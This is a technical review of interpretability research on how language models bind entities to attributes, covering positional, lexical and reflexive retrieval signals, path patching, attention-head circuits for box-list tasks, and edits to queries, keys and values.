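They also swapped the order labels at the characters and objects. When they froze the vectors at the drinks, editing layers 20 to 34 changed the answer to the other drink. When they let the model recompute those vectors, the swap largely failed, as expected if the model copies labels from the characters and objects to the drinks.

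Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback handles stories that state whether one character can see the other. They took a story in which a character could not see the other's actions and patched in activations from a version in which the character could. Patching the visibility sentence alone changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the later tokens alone did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both worked. They attribute this gap to a mismatch, in which one patch alone changes the pointer but not the address, or the reverse. But the gap would also appear if the model gradually copied the information to the later tokens over those layers, because each patch alone would then transfer only part of it.

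The mechanism may extend beyond templated stories. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct held a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59. The pointer occupied a different subspace than it did in the templated stories, so directions found with one kind of story may not work for another.

The main weakness of the earlier work is its short lists. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of conference slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, points out that this work used a single task, two groups of words per prompt, and questions that always asked for the last word in a group.

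### Three signals that predict different answers

To see what happens in longer lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like these:

| Place | Host | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Unedited answer | tea | pie |

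They copy the donor's vector at the answer position into the host, just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model says next depends on which signal it follows:

- The *positional signal* identifies a pair by its order index. Ann is in the donor's second pair, so the signal leads to the host's second pair, and the model answers "jam".
- The *lexical signal* identifies a pair by the name in the question. That name is "Ann" in the donor, and Ann loves ale in the host, so the model answers "ale".
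- The *reflexive signal* is a direct pointer to the answer word. It leads to "pie" wherever that word appears in the host, so the model answers "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the last layer before a patch carried over the donor's finished answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the answer position held the relevant information in layers 16 to 18. They tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and ran all ten of their tasks on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks include people filling glasses, musicians playing instruments and objects in boxes.

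### Order works at the ends of the list

With 20 groups of words in the prompt, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it predicted only about 20% of the answers, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Many of the remaining answers followed the lexical or reflexive signal. Those that matched none of the three signals clustered around the group the positional signal pointed to. For example, a patch that pointed to the tenth group might produce the answer from the ninth or the twelfth. So the order information was still present, but it was too imprecise to identify a single group.

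The same pattern appeared in all nine models, and it held when Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording within a list, as in "is stored in box A" and "ended up in box B". In the Qwen family, larger models had a stronger positional signal. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has since studied this kind of task using a method that sorts prompts by whether a proposed explanation holds for them.

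The unedited model's accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, so the low figure for the middle of the list does not mean that it often gets those items wrong. In an ordinary run, all three signals lead to the same item, but patching makes them conflict. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals shared, even in the middle of the list.

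The signals also affect each other. When the lexical signal pointed close to the positional signal's target, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When it pointed close to the reflexive signal's target, the lexical effect weakened. So an edit that changes only the order label may succeed or fail depending on which other items the unchanged signals point to.

### Why some questions need a direct pointer

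The answer's place in its group determines which of the other two signals compensates for the blurred order. In "Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Tim love?", the word "tea" comes after "Tim", so its vector can include Tim's name as an address. A lookup for "Tim" from the answer position can then find "tea", which is called the lexical route.

Now suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", and causal masking prevents any information about tea from reaching Tim's vector. A search for "tea" therefore cannot lead to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose this route instead:

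1. The model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" in the list.
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, that token retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea".
3. The pointer moves to the answer position, where the model uses it to find "Tim" and copy the name.

They call this signal reflexive because the pointer starts at "Tim" and leads back to it. As their account predicts, answers that came first in their group depended mainly on the reflexive signal, and answers that came last depended mainly on the lexical one. Answers in the middle of a three-word group depended on both.

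Attention-blocking experiments in Gemma 2 2B support this distinction. For questions that need the reflexive signal, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token right after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that can use the lexical signal, they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed words at every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The question already contains the name needed for a lexical search, but the model has to get a reflexive pointer from the list.

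The extra step is also consistent with the order in which the layers use information. At the listed words, the model used reflexive information in layers 6 to 12 and positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19.

Causal masking explains why a lexical search fails here, but it does not prove that the model uses a pointer. The model could instead copy the word "Tim" itself to "tea" and later read the answer from there. Both mechanisms predict the donor's answer in the original prompts.

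### Removing the donor's answer from the host

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patched vector contains the answer itself or only a pointer to it by changing the donor so that its answer appears nowhere in the host. For example, Ann now loves cod in the donor, while the only items in the host are still ale, jam, pie and tea. If the vector contains the answer, the model should output "cod". If it contains only a pointer, the pointer has no match in the host.

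The test used Gemma 2 2B and questions about the first word in each group. When patched at the last layer before retrieval, the model did not give the missing word. It relied instead on the positional signal, and its answers scattered around the position that signal indicated.

The model might have found the word but not output it because the host prompt didn't contain it. A patch at the next layer, where the model has already retrieved the answer, tested this. The model then output the missing word, so it can output a word that the host prompt lacks.

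A related test left the answer word in the host but stopped the answer position from attending to it. This prevented the model from giving the donor's answer at the earlier layer but made no difference one layer later. Both tests suggest that the model first carries information for finding the word and only then retrieves the word.

The pointer must still contain some information about the word's identity, because in the main example the patched model can find "pie" even though it is in the donor's second pair and the host's third. The pointer can select "pie" from the words in the host, but it cannot make the model say "pie" if the host doesn't contain it. So a patch that produces the donor's answer has moved more than an order index, but it has not necessarily copied the answer itself.

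### A formula for mixing the signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula that predicts how the patched model will score each item. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the places in the list to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. The score of the item at place i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The term 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the item that the lexical signal points to and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way. Both signals therefore favour exactly one item. N is the normal distribution, or bell curve, so the positional signal also favours the neighbours of i_P. The width of the curve depends on the place in a list of n items:

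σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The experimenters fitted the weights and the three width parameters to the patched model's behaviour. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

An example with invented weights shows how one formula can fit both the ends and the middle of a list. Let w_pos be 10 and the lexical weight 3, with no reflexive signal, and suppose the lexical signal points to place 18 of 20. If the positional signal points to place 1 with a width of 0.5, the first item scores about 8, and the softmax gives it almost 99% of the probability. If the positional signal points to place 10 with a width of 4, it adds at most about 1 to any item's score. The item at place 18 then gets about 41% and the tenth item about 5%, with most of the rest going to items around the tenth.

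To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched 150 prompts for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R. With 20 possible places for each signal, this gave 8,000 average probability distributions. They used 70% of these for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The formula has only 44 parameters for lists of this length.

They measured the similarity between a predicted distribution p and the model's distribution q as

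similarity = 1 − ½ KL(p‖m) − ½ KL(q‖m)

where m is the average of p and q, and KL(p‖m) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i). The similarity is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no items. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, according to whether the answer came first, second or third in its group.

| Signals in the formula | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
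| All three, with order exact instead of blurred | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred order only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact order only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all items equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for exact order and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Exact order can score below a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one item. For example, if the model divides its answers equally among five of the 20 items, including the one that order predicts, exact order scores 0.39 and a uniform guess scores 0.45.

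Order matters more than the comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 suggests, because much of the gap comes from requiring the order signal to be exact. Blurred order alone averages 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it averages 0.83 on the same task, compared with 0.93 for the full formula. The results are strong evidence against a model that uses only a precise order index, but they also suggest that a blurred index accounts for much of the full formula's score.

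The "95% agreement" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report refers to this similarity, not to the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The distributions are averages over many prompts, so the formula could fit them well and still miss differences caused by particular words. The formula has no term for interactions between signals, but this does not seem to reduce its accuracy much.

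### More items or more text

Adding groups to a list also makes the text longer, and either change could make the positional signal less reliable. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, the signal became less reliable in the middle of the list as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens.

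Probe results support this. Probes easily distinguished the first and last groups from the others, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased with the number of groups. The model may therefore encode the middle positions less distinctly even before it searches for any of them.

In the box task, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, with up to 500 tokens in each gap and about 10,000 in total. Gemma 2 2B behaved much as before until the text was roughly ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical signal weakened, and the share of answers at or near the place indicated by order rose slightly. The order signal also became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was stronger in the second half.

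Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often neglect material in the middle of long texts. A weaker lexical signal would make the model rely more on an imprecise order signal. The idea is plausible, but the padding experiment covered only one model and one task, and it measured responses to patches, not ordinary mistakes. The explanation also fits imperfectly, because the order signal was weak from the second group onwards, not just in the middle.

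### How architecture and training change the mixture

All nine models apply rotary position embedding in every layer. Many newer models vary their position encoding from layer to layer. Some leave it out of the *global* layers, which can attend to the whole text, and keep it in *local* layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the three-signal test on 22 models with lists of 20. Thirteen used the same rotary encoding throughout, and nine were hybrids. The table shows how often patched answers from five of these models followed each signal, averaged over all tasks.

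| Model | Encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same throughout | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same throughout | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% | 27.4% | 8.0% |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 21.8% | 23.8% | 17.5% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 4 2B | Hybrid | 17.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 3.0% |

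The positional signal was the most common of the three in every model with uniform encoding, while either the lexical or the reflexive signal was the most common in every hybrid. But the gap between the two groups is small, as Llama 3.1 8B and Command R7B show. The positional column also counts only exact matches, so it understates the influence of order if many of the other answers are near misses in these models too.

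The hybrids differ from the other models in more than their position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another group had trained with the same settings. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was 0.30 with rotary encoding and global attention in every layer. It was no lower when half of the layers used local attention, but it fell to 0.14 when the remaining global layers also had no position encoding.

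A probe could recover an item's order index with 95% accuracy in the fully rotary model but only 83% in the hybrid. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the index is harder to learn when the only layers with position encoding attend to just 128 tokens at a time. But position encoding is not the only influence. On a box task that strongly favours the lexical signal, even the fully rotary small model followed that signal in 57% of cases and the positional signal in 18%.

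Training data can also change the mixture. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on text describing up to eight coloured shapes. The model answered perfectly on lists of up to eight, but its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. The three-signal test showed that its final layer relied almost entirely on order.

They then trained it on images of the shapes, which have no fixed reading order, and later added back some of the text. The model now relied mainly on the lexical signal, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had never trained on more than eight objects. Part of the gain may come from images having more tokens than text. Adding filler tokens to the text-only training raised accuracy to 57.5%, which accounts for over 60% of the improvement, and also made the model's binding less dependent on order.

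## Finding the attention heads that fetch the attribute

Patching the whole vector at the answer position shows at which layers the answer replaces a pointer, but not which attention heads bring in either one. A model such as Llama-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. To find the heads responsible, researchers need an edit that changes only what one head passes to one later component.

### Path patching, one connection at a time

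A head adds its output to the residual stream, which the model turns into logits after the last layer. That output can affect the answer directly, or indirectly through later heads that use it. Replacing the output changes both effects at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate them.

A toy network that Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use as a running example makes the difference concrete. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and its output is

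y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ triples its own. If the host input is 1, then f₀ gives 2, f₁ gives 9 and the output is 12. With a donor input of 2, f₀ would give 4. Inserting that 4 everywhere raises the output to 20. Inserting it only where f₀ adds directly to the output gives 14, and inserting it only where f₁ takes it as input gives 18. So most of f₀'s effect on the output comes through f₁.

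In a transformer, the procedure for one sending head and one receiving head is as follows:

1. Run the model on the host and the donor, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the host again with the donor's output at the sender. Hold every other head at its host output, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record the query that the receiver would now compute. The receiver's own output stays fixed during this run, so the change goes no further.
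4. Run the host once more with the sender back to normal. Overwrite only the receiver's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.
5. Measure how much the score of the right answer changes.

The experimenter can record the receiver's key or value instead of its query, or use the final residual stream as the receiver to measure the sender's direct effect on the answer. To search for heads, the experimenter starts with those that directly affect the logits, makes them the receivers, looks for the heads that affect them, and repeats the process, working back towards the start of the prompt.

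Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads in GPT-2 small this way, using the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Four of these heads steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name, "John". They signal both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Replacing their outputs so that only the position signal pointed to the wrong name lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing the model's preference. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. Lengthening the text at the front of the sentence made no difference, so the position signal is not a token count from the start.

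Path patching tests whether a connection matters but, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress, doesn't show what the connected parts compute. They also show that a set of connections needs testing as a whole. When they tested a standard account of how heads continue a repeated phrase in a small two-layer model, its three parts explained 49% to 64% of the effect individually, but the complete account explained only 28%.

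### A circuit for the box task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, several of whom later proposed the lookback mechanism, applied path patching to binding in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They used the box lists with seven pairs. Llama-7B answers 66% of the questions correctly, compared with the 14% expected from choosing randomly among the seven items.

Their donors change the items, the letters and the question, so that they contain nothing useful for answering the host. For each connection, they computed

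score = (p_patched − p_host) / p_host

where p is the probability of the right item. A score of −0.2 means that the patch removed a fifth of that probability. They kept the connections with the most negative scores and ended up with 90 heads in four groups.

A ranking doesn't determine how many heads to keep, and several heads may do the same job. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested each head with some of its group missing. They removed up to 30% of the group, choosing the heads whose absence made the tested head matter most, and then removed the tested head too. If accuracy changed by less than 1%, they dropped it from the circuit. Removing the other heads first prevented them from compensating for the loss of the tested head and hiding its effect. The pruning left 72 heads, counting a head once for each token position where it acts. Four heads appear in more than one group, so there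 are 67 different heads out of 1,024.

| Group | Where it acts | Heads | Apparent role | Accuracy of the whole model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | Box's letter in the list | 5 | Gather information from their own phrase | 58% |
| Position detectors | Box's letter in the question | 20 | Find the item's place in the list | 4% |
| Position transmitters | Answer position | 7 | Carry that place to the answer position | 23% |
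| Value fetchers | Answer position | 40 | Attend to the item and copy it | 19% |

The structure readers feed into the value vectors of the position detectors, which feed into the value vectors of the position transmitters. The transmitters then change the *queries* of the value fetchers, and so determine which item those heads attend to. Information about the item goes directly from its token in the list to the answer position, without passing through the box's letter.

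To test whether the 72 heads are sufficient, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts. The model still scored 66%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Averaging removes whatever varies between prompts, such as which box holds the coffee. Unlike setting the outputs to zero, it keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the prompt is a list of boxes. All the MLPs also stayed in place. So these heads are enough to supply the binding, but they could not do the task alone.

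The last column of the table shows which groups are necessary. Removing the value fetchers or either position group cuts accuracy to between 4% and 23%, so the model needs all three, but it mostly works without the structure readers.

A circuit can recover all of the model's accuracy without containing every relevant head. Some heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that leaves out both helpful and harmful heads can still match the full model's accuracy. In the same work, Prakash and colleagues took a larger circuit they had found in a fine-tuned model and ran it in Llama-7B. It scored 77%, compared with 66% for the full Llama-7B, which suggests that some of the heads it left out were harmful.

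Later researchers have kept this approach. Tang and colleagues looked for the same four groups in prompts where the contents of the boxes change. Oh and Demberg used path patching and the same 1% threshold to find their rebinding circuit.

### Giving each group a role

The roles in the table come mainly from a method that Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, developed for arithmetic. The experimenter writes down what should happen to the answer if a patch hits the right components (the *desiderata*), and gradient descent then searches for components that behave that way. Each candidate component gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

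w · (host output) + (1 − w) · (donor output)

A penalty discourages patching more components than necessary. After training, each weight becomes 0 or 1, so the result is a list of components to patch. This method can find heads that change the answer only when patched together, which testing heads one by one would miss.

Davies and colleagues looked for the components in LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable x before the model adds it to or subtracts it from another number. They set two requirements. Patching from a donor with a different x should produce the donor's answer, and patching from a donor that subtracts instead of adding should change nothing. They scored only the first digit of each answer.

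| What they patched | Follows the donor's x | Ignores the donor's operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 91% |
| Ten components chosen by the first requirement alone | 93% | 11% |
| Ten components chosen by both | 84% | 82% |

With only the first requirement, the search selected late MLPs, which probably hold the finished result of the sum. The second requirement excludes them because a finished result depends on the operation. With both requirements, the search selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP. These ten components did about as well on multiplication, which was not used to select them. A binding patch that only carries over the donor's answer has the same flaw as the late MLPs.

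Prakash and colleagues used three requirements, each with its own donor. In their host prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the donor prompt, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| What the heads might carry | Donor's question | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | Box B | cup |
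| The box's letter | Box Y | pot |
| The item's place in the list | Box C | cross |

All 40 value fetchers met the first requirement, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters met the third. The structure readers, which are named only for where they attend, met none of the three. The test for the box's letter is a little unfair because the donor's list has no Box Y, so a head that carries a letter only after finding it in the list would have nothing to carry.

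Prakash and colleagues then varied the donor's list to see what kind of position the position transmitters carry. With filler at the front, or between an item and its box, the model gave the item at the matching place in the host's list 35% to 38% of the time. This suggests that the transmitters carry an order index rather than a token position. When the researchers added an extra pair at the front but did not count it in predicting the item, the model gave the predicted item only 25% of the time, as expected if the model counts that pair. Merely mentioning three extra boxes before the right pair reduced the figure to 20%.

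Even the strongest of these effects left most answers unexplained, perhaps because the patch covered only a few heads, or because order is only one of the signals the model uses. One result also fits poorly with Dai and colleagues' finding that a model records order even when the text binds nothing. When the donor stated that the wheel was *not* in Box G and then asked what Box G contained, the figure was 18%, barely above chance. But that question has no correct answer, so the model may not have done an ordinary lookup.

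### What fine-tuning changed

Prakash and colleagues repeated these tests on three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Two of them, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned on arithmetic, yet their accuracy on the box task rose from 66% to 82%. The third, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on conversations and scored 67%. The heads from the original circuit recovered 89% of Goat's accuracy, 88% of FLoat's and 97% of Vicuna's, and each group of heads kept its role.

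A new search in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each. Prakash and colleagues describe these circuits as roughly containing the original one, which slightly overstates the overlap. Counted group by group, each contains 54 of the original 72 heads, including only 27 of the 40 value fetchers.

To find the source of the improvement, they patched between models instead of between prompts. They gave both models the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat or FLoat. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned model, and patching the position transmitters produced a smaller but still substantial gain. The patches could easily have failed, since fine-tuning might have changed how the heads encode information.

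The result is evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism rather than building a new one. It is weaker evidence about which step improved. The value fetchers come last, and what they copy depends on their queries, so their outputs include any improvement in the earlier groups. The gain from the position transmitters shows that at least part of the improvement happens before the model fetches the item.

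### Objects with several features

Each box in these prompts holds one item, so a head that attends to the right pair has only one item to copy. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*, studied a harder case in which each object has two features. For example, a prompt says that a table is small and orange and a phone is green and big, and the model has to give the colour of the phone.

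Using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a change in the prompt reaches the answer through each component, Han and McClelland found a small set of heads in the upper layers that locate the requested kind of feature and copy it. These heads were both sufficient and necessary for the task. If a head can fetch "green" directly from its own token for a question about colour, and "big" for one about size, the model does not need to gather everything about the phone into one vector first, perhaps at the last word of its description.

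I don't think this finding conflicts with binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt's account doesn't require an object's attributes to be gathered in one place, so "green" and "big" could each carry the phone's label at their own tokens. The heads that Han and McClelland describe need some such label. A head whose query specified only colour would attend to "orange" as much as "green", so the query must specify both the phone and colour. The feature's place in the description wouldn't be enough either, because the colour comes second for the table and first for the phone. The finding does count against the stronger view that a binding ID marks a single record of everything about an object, though a model might form such a record and not use it for this question.

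An experiment in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) suggests that a model can lose one part of the query and keep the other. The prompts list three coloured objects and ask for the colour of one. Certain heads at the answer position normally attend to the object's name in the question. Blocking that attention made the model choose at random among the three colours, so it still retrieved a colour from the list but had lost the information about which object the question meant.

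Models that read images seem to divide this work similarly. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, distinguish heads that find an object's position from heads that retrieve its features. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a comparable chain, in which the fetching heads retrieve only about one letter's worth of content at a time. When the model had to write the word beside a shape in the image, patching these heads' image values therefore made it write the other image's word in only 1.4% of cases. Most binding prompts would not reveal this limit because their attributes are single tokens.

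### "Retrieval heads" in long documents

The term "retrieval head" has another use, which comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that it answers. A head scores a hit whenever the token that it attends to most is part of the needle and is also the token that the model is writing. If k is the set of needle tokens and g the set that the head copies, then

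retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle (the text to be retrieved) that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Disabling the top 50 lowered the models' scores on the test to below 50, while disabling 50 random heads lowered them much less.

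This definition measures copying, but the binding experiments study how a head selects the right item from several. The needle is the only relevant sentence in the document, so a head can score well without distinguishing one pair from another, whereas in a list of boxes every item is a plausible answer. The score also misses heads that matter for binding. Position detectors and transmitters would score zero because they do not copy the answer, as would a head that attends to "Thailand" when the model is about to write "Bangkok". *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) makes a similar point about heads that retrieve by meaning. Some value fetchers may well be retrieval heads in Wu and colleagues' sense, but a high copying score would not show how they select the right item.

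The list of copying heads depends on how one measures them. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compared two reasonable scores for these heads in OLMo and found a rank correlation of only 0.54. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), the set of active heads also changes from one generated token to the next.

### What attention patterns leave out

Looking for heads that attend to the right attribute can't replace patching, because an attention pattern does not show what a head copies or whether later layers use it. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names much as the name-copying heads do, but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Judged by their attention alone, these heads would have looked like part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

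A head can also give the attribute a high share of its attention without helping the model retrieve it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened Pythia 1B for heads involved in matching two people with two cities. The five top-ranked heads gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. They mainly acted as *attention sinks*, heads that direct their attention to the first token, where there is little to retrieve. However, Pythia 1B named the right city only 49% of the time, so it may not have had much of a binding mechanism to find.

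### Backup heads

Disabling a head has the opposite weakness, since it can make an important head look useless. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues call them *backup* heads. They suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused this behavior, but *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without it.

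Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Such repair was common, but its size varied from token to token within the same head and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Some of it came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual vector, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. This may account for about 30% of the repair.

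Path patching avoids part of the problem by holding all the other heads fixed when it measures a head's direct effect on the logits, so no backup head can respond. This let Wang and colleagues identify the three main heads even though the model performed almost as well without them. But the same search misses backup heads, because they do little in an ordinary run.

This probably explains some of the gaps in the box circuits. Without its value fetchers, the Llama-7B circuit scores 0%, while the full model still scores 19%. The gap is much larger in FLoat-7B, where removing all 68 value fetchers leaves the circuit at 8% but the full model at 51%, so heads outside the circuit can still fetch the right item about half the time. Prakash and colleagues could not tell whether these are backup heads or ordinary ones that their search missed. Either way, if an edit redirects only the known value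 fetchers, other heads may still copy the original attribute and counteract the edit.

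## Editing queries, keys and values inside the retrieval heads

Once experimenters know which heads retrieve an attribute, they can separately edit each head's query (which specifies what to retrieve), keys (which are matched against the query) and values (which the head copies). Editing the query doesn't change the keys or values of the listed items, so a later question about another object should get its usual answer. Swapping two items' keys or values should change the answers about both objects.

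Since the answer alone cannot distinguish a key exchange from a value exchange, researchers often measure attention as well.

### Preparing a key edit

In models with rotary embedding, the rotation mixes token position into each key before the head uses it. Subtracting the average first key from the average second key after this step therefore gives a difference that includes token position as well as any label. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which studies how models attribute their own answers, undoes the rotation before subtracting.

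They also keep the key's length constant, because a longer key gives larger scores even if it points the same way. Let u be the direction to edit, c* the new coordinate along it, and r the rest of the unrotated key y. The edited key is then

y* = c*u + √(|y|² − c*²) · r/|r|

For example, changing the first coordinate of the key (3, 4) to 4 gives (4, 3), which still has length 5. The same study edits values by replacing the coordinate and leaving the rest unchanged, which would turn (3, 4) into (4, 4).

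Several heads may share one set of keys. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set, so overwriting a stored key would affect all four. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* avoids this by recomputing the attention scores of one head at a time.

### Order and name within one head

A key can match a query by order index, by the object's name, or by both. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the two in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, using lists of nine objects in boxes. For each feature, the researchers compare keys that match the query on that feature with keys that do not:

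ΔC = E[q k_matchᵀ] − E[q k_otherᵀ]

Here E is an average over many prompts. The strongest directions of ΔC show where the feature lies in the queries and in the keys. To isolate order, they shuffled the list but always asked about the same object. To isolate the name, they compared the same box when it held the requested object and when it held a different one.

Order took up two or three dimensions of the keys, and the name nine or ten. The researchers exchanged only these dimensions between the right box and a randomly chosen one. Exchanging either the order or the name part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

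So editing only the order label in a key leaves part of the original match intact within the same head. This may be one reason why swapping order labels alone can fail, though the test measured attention, not the model's answers.

### Moving a request to another list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested query and key edits on questions that select an item by its category. For example, they might ask Llama-70B for the fruit in the donor's list and the vehicle in the host's list. The lists share no items, so carrying over the donor's answer could not by itself make the model name the fruit in the host's list.

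Patching the query of a single head was often too weak because other heads counteracted the change. A mask was therefore trained over all the heads, much as in the work of Davies and colleagues, and it selected 79, less than 2% of the total. Patching all of their queries made the host's fruit rank highest among the listed items in 86% of cases. Averaging each donor query over prompts that placed the fruit at different points in the list removed order information and slightly improved the result.

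They then also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the host's list. With this edit, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The patched query still matched the fruit's key, but that key was now attached to the unrelated item.

These edits depend on the question coming after the list. When the question came first, query patching almost never worked. The model could then mark each item as a match or a non-match while reading it, and later retrieve the marked item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues added this mark to a third item, the model chose that item, even though it did not match the question in either the donor or the host prompt. Selecting a fruit is easier than finding an arbitrary partner, since "apple" is a fruit in every prompt. Still, most binding experiments also put the question last, so their query edits may not work when it comes first.

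### A circuit for swapped boxes

Oh and Demberg studied queries and keys in a task where the text changes the bindings. In the prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Then comes an instruction to swap the items of Box S and Box R, followed by a question about what Box R contains, so the right answer is "sock".

The model could update its record of every box as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave the original record alone and apply the swap only when it answers. In the second case, when asked about Box R, which has the first label, the model would switch to the second label and use that to retrieve the sock. Oh and Demberg call this *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*.

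They first patched residual vectors in Gemma 2 9B to trace where the information travels. The identity of the item, "sock", went directly from its own token to the answer position in the later layers. Information about the two boxes mattered mainly from the swap sentence onwards, not where the boxes first appeared. Patching the final colon had a stronger and more consistent effect than patching the full stop after the swap. This is weak evidence that rebinding happens at the end, because the answer has to reach the final colon either way. The direct route from "sock" to the answer is better evidence that the original list stays in use.

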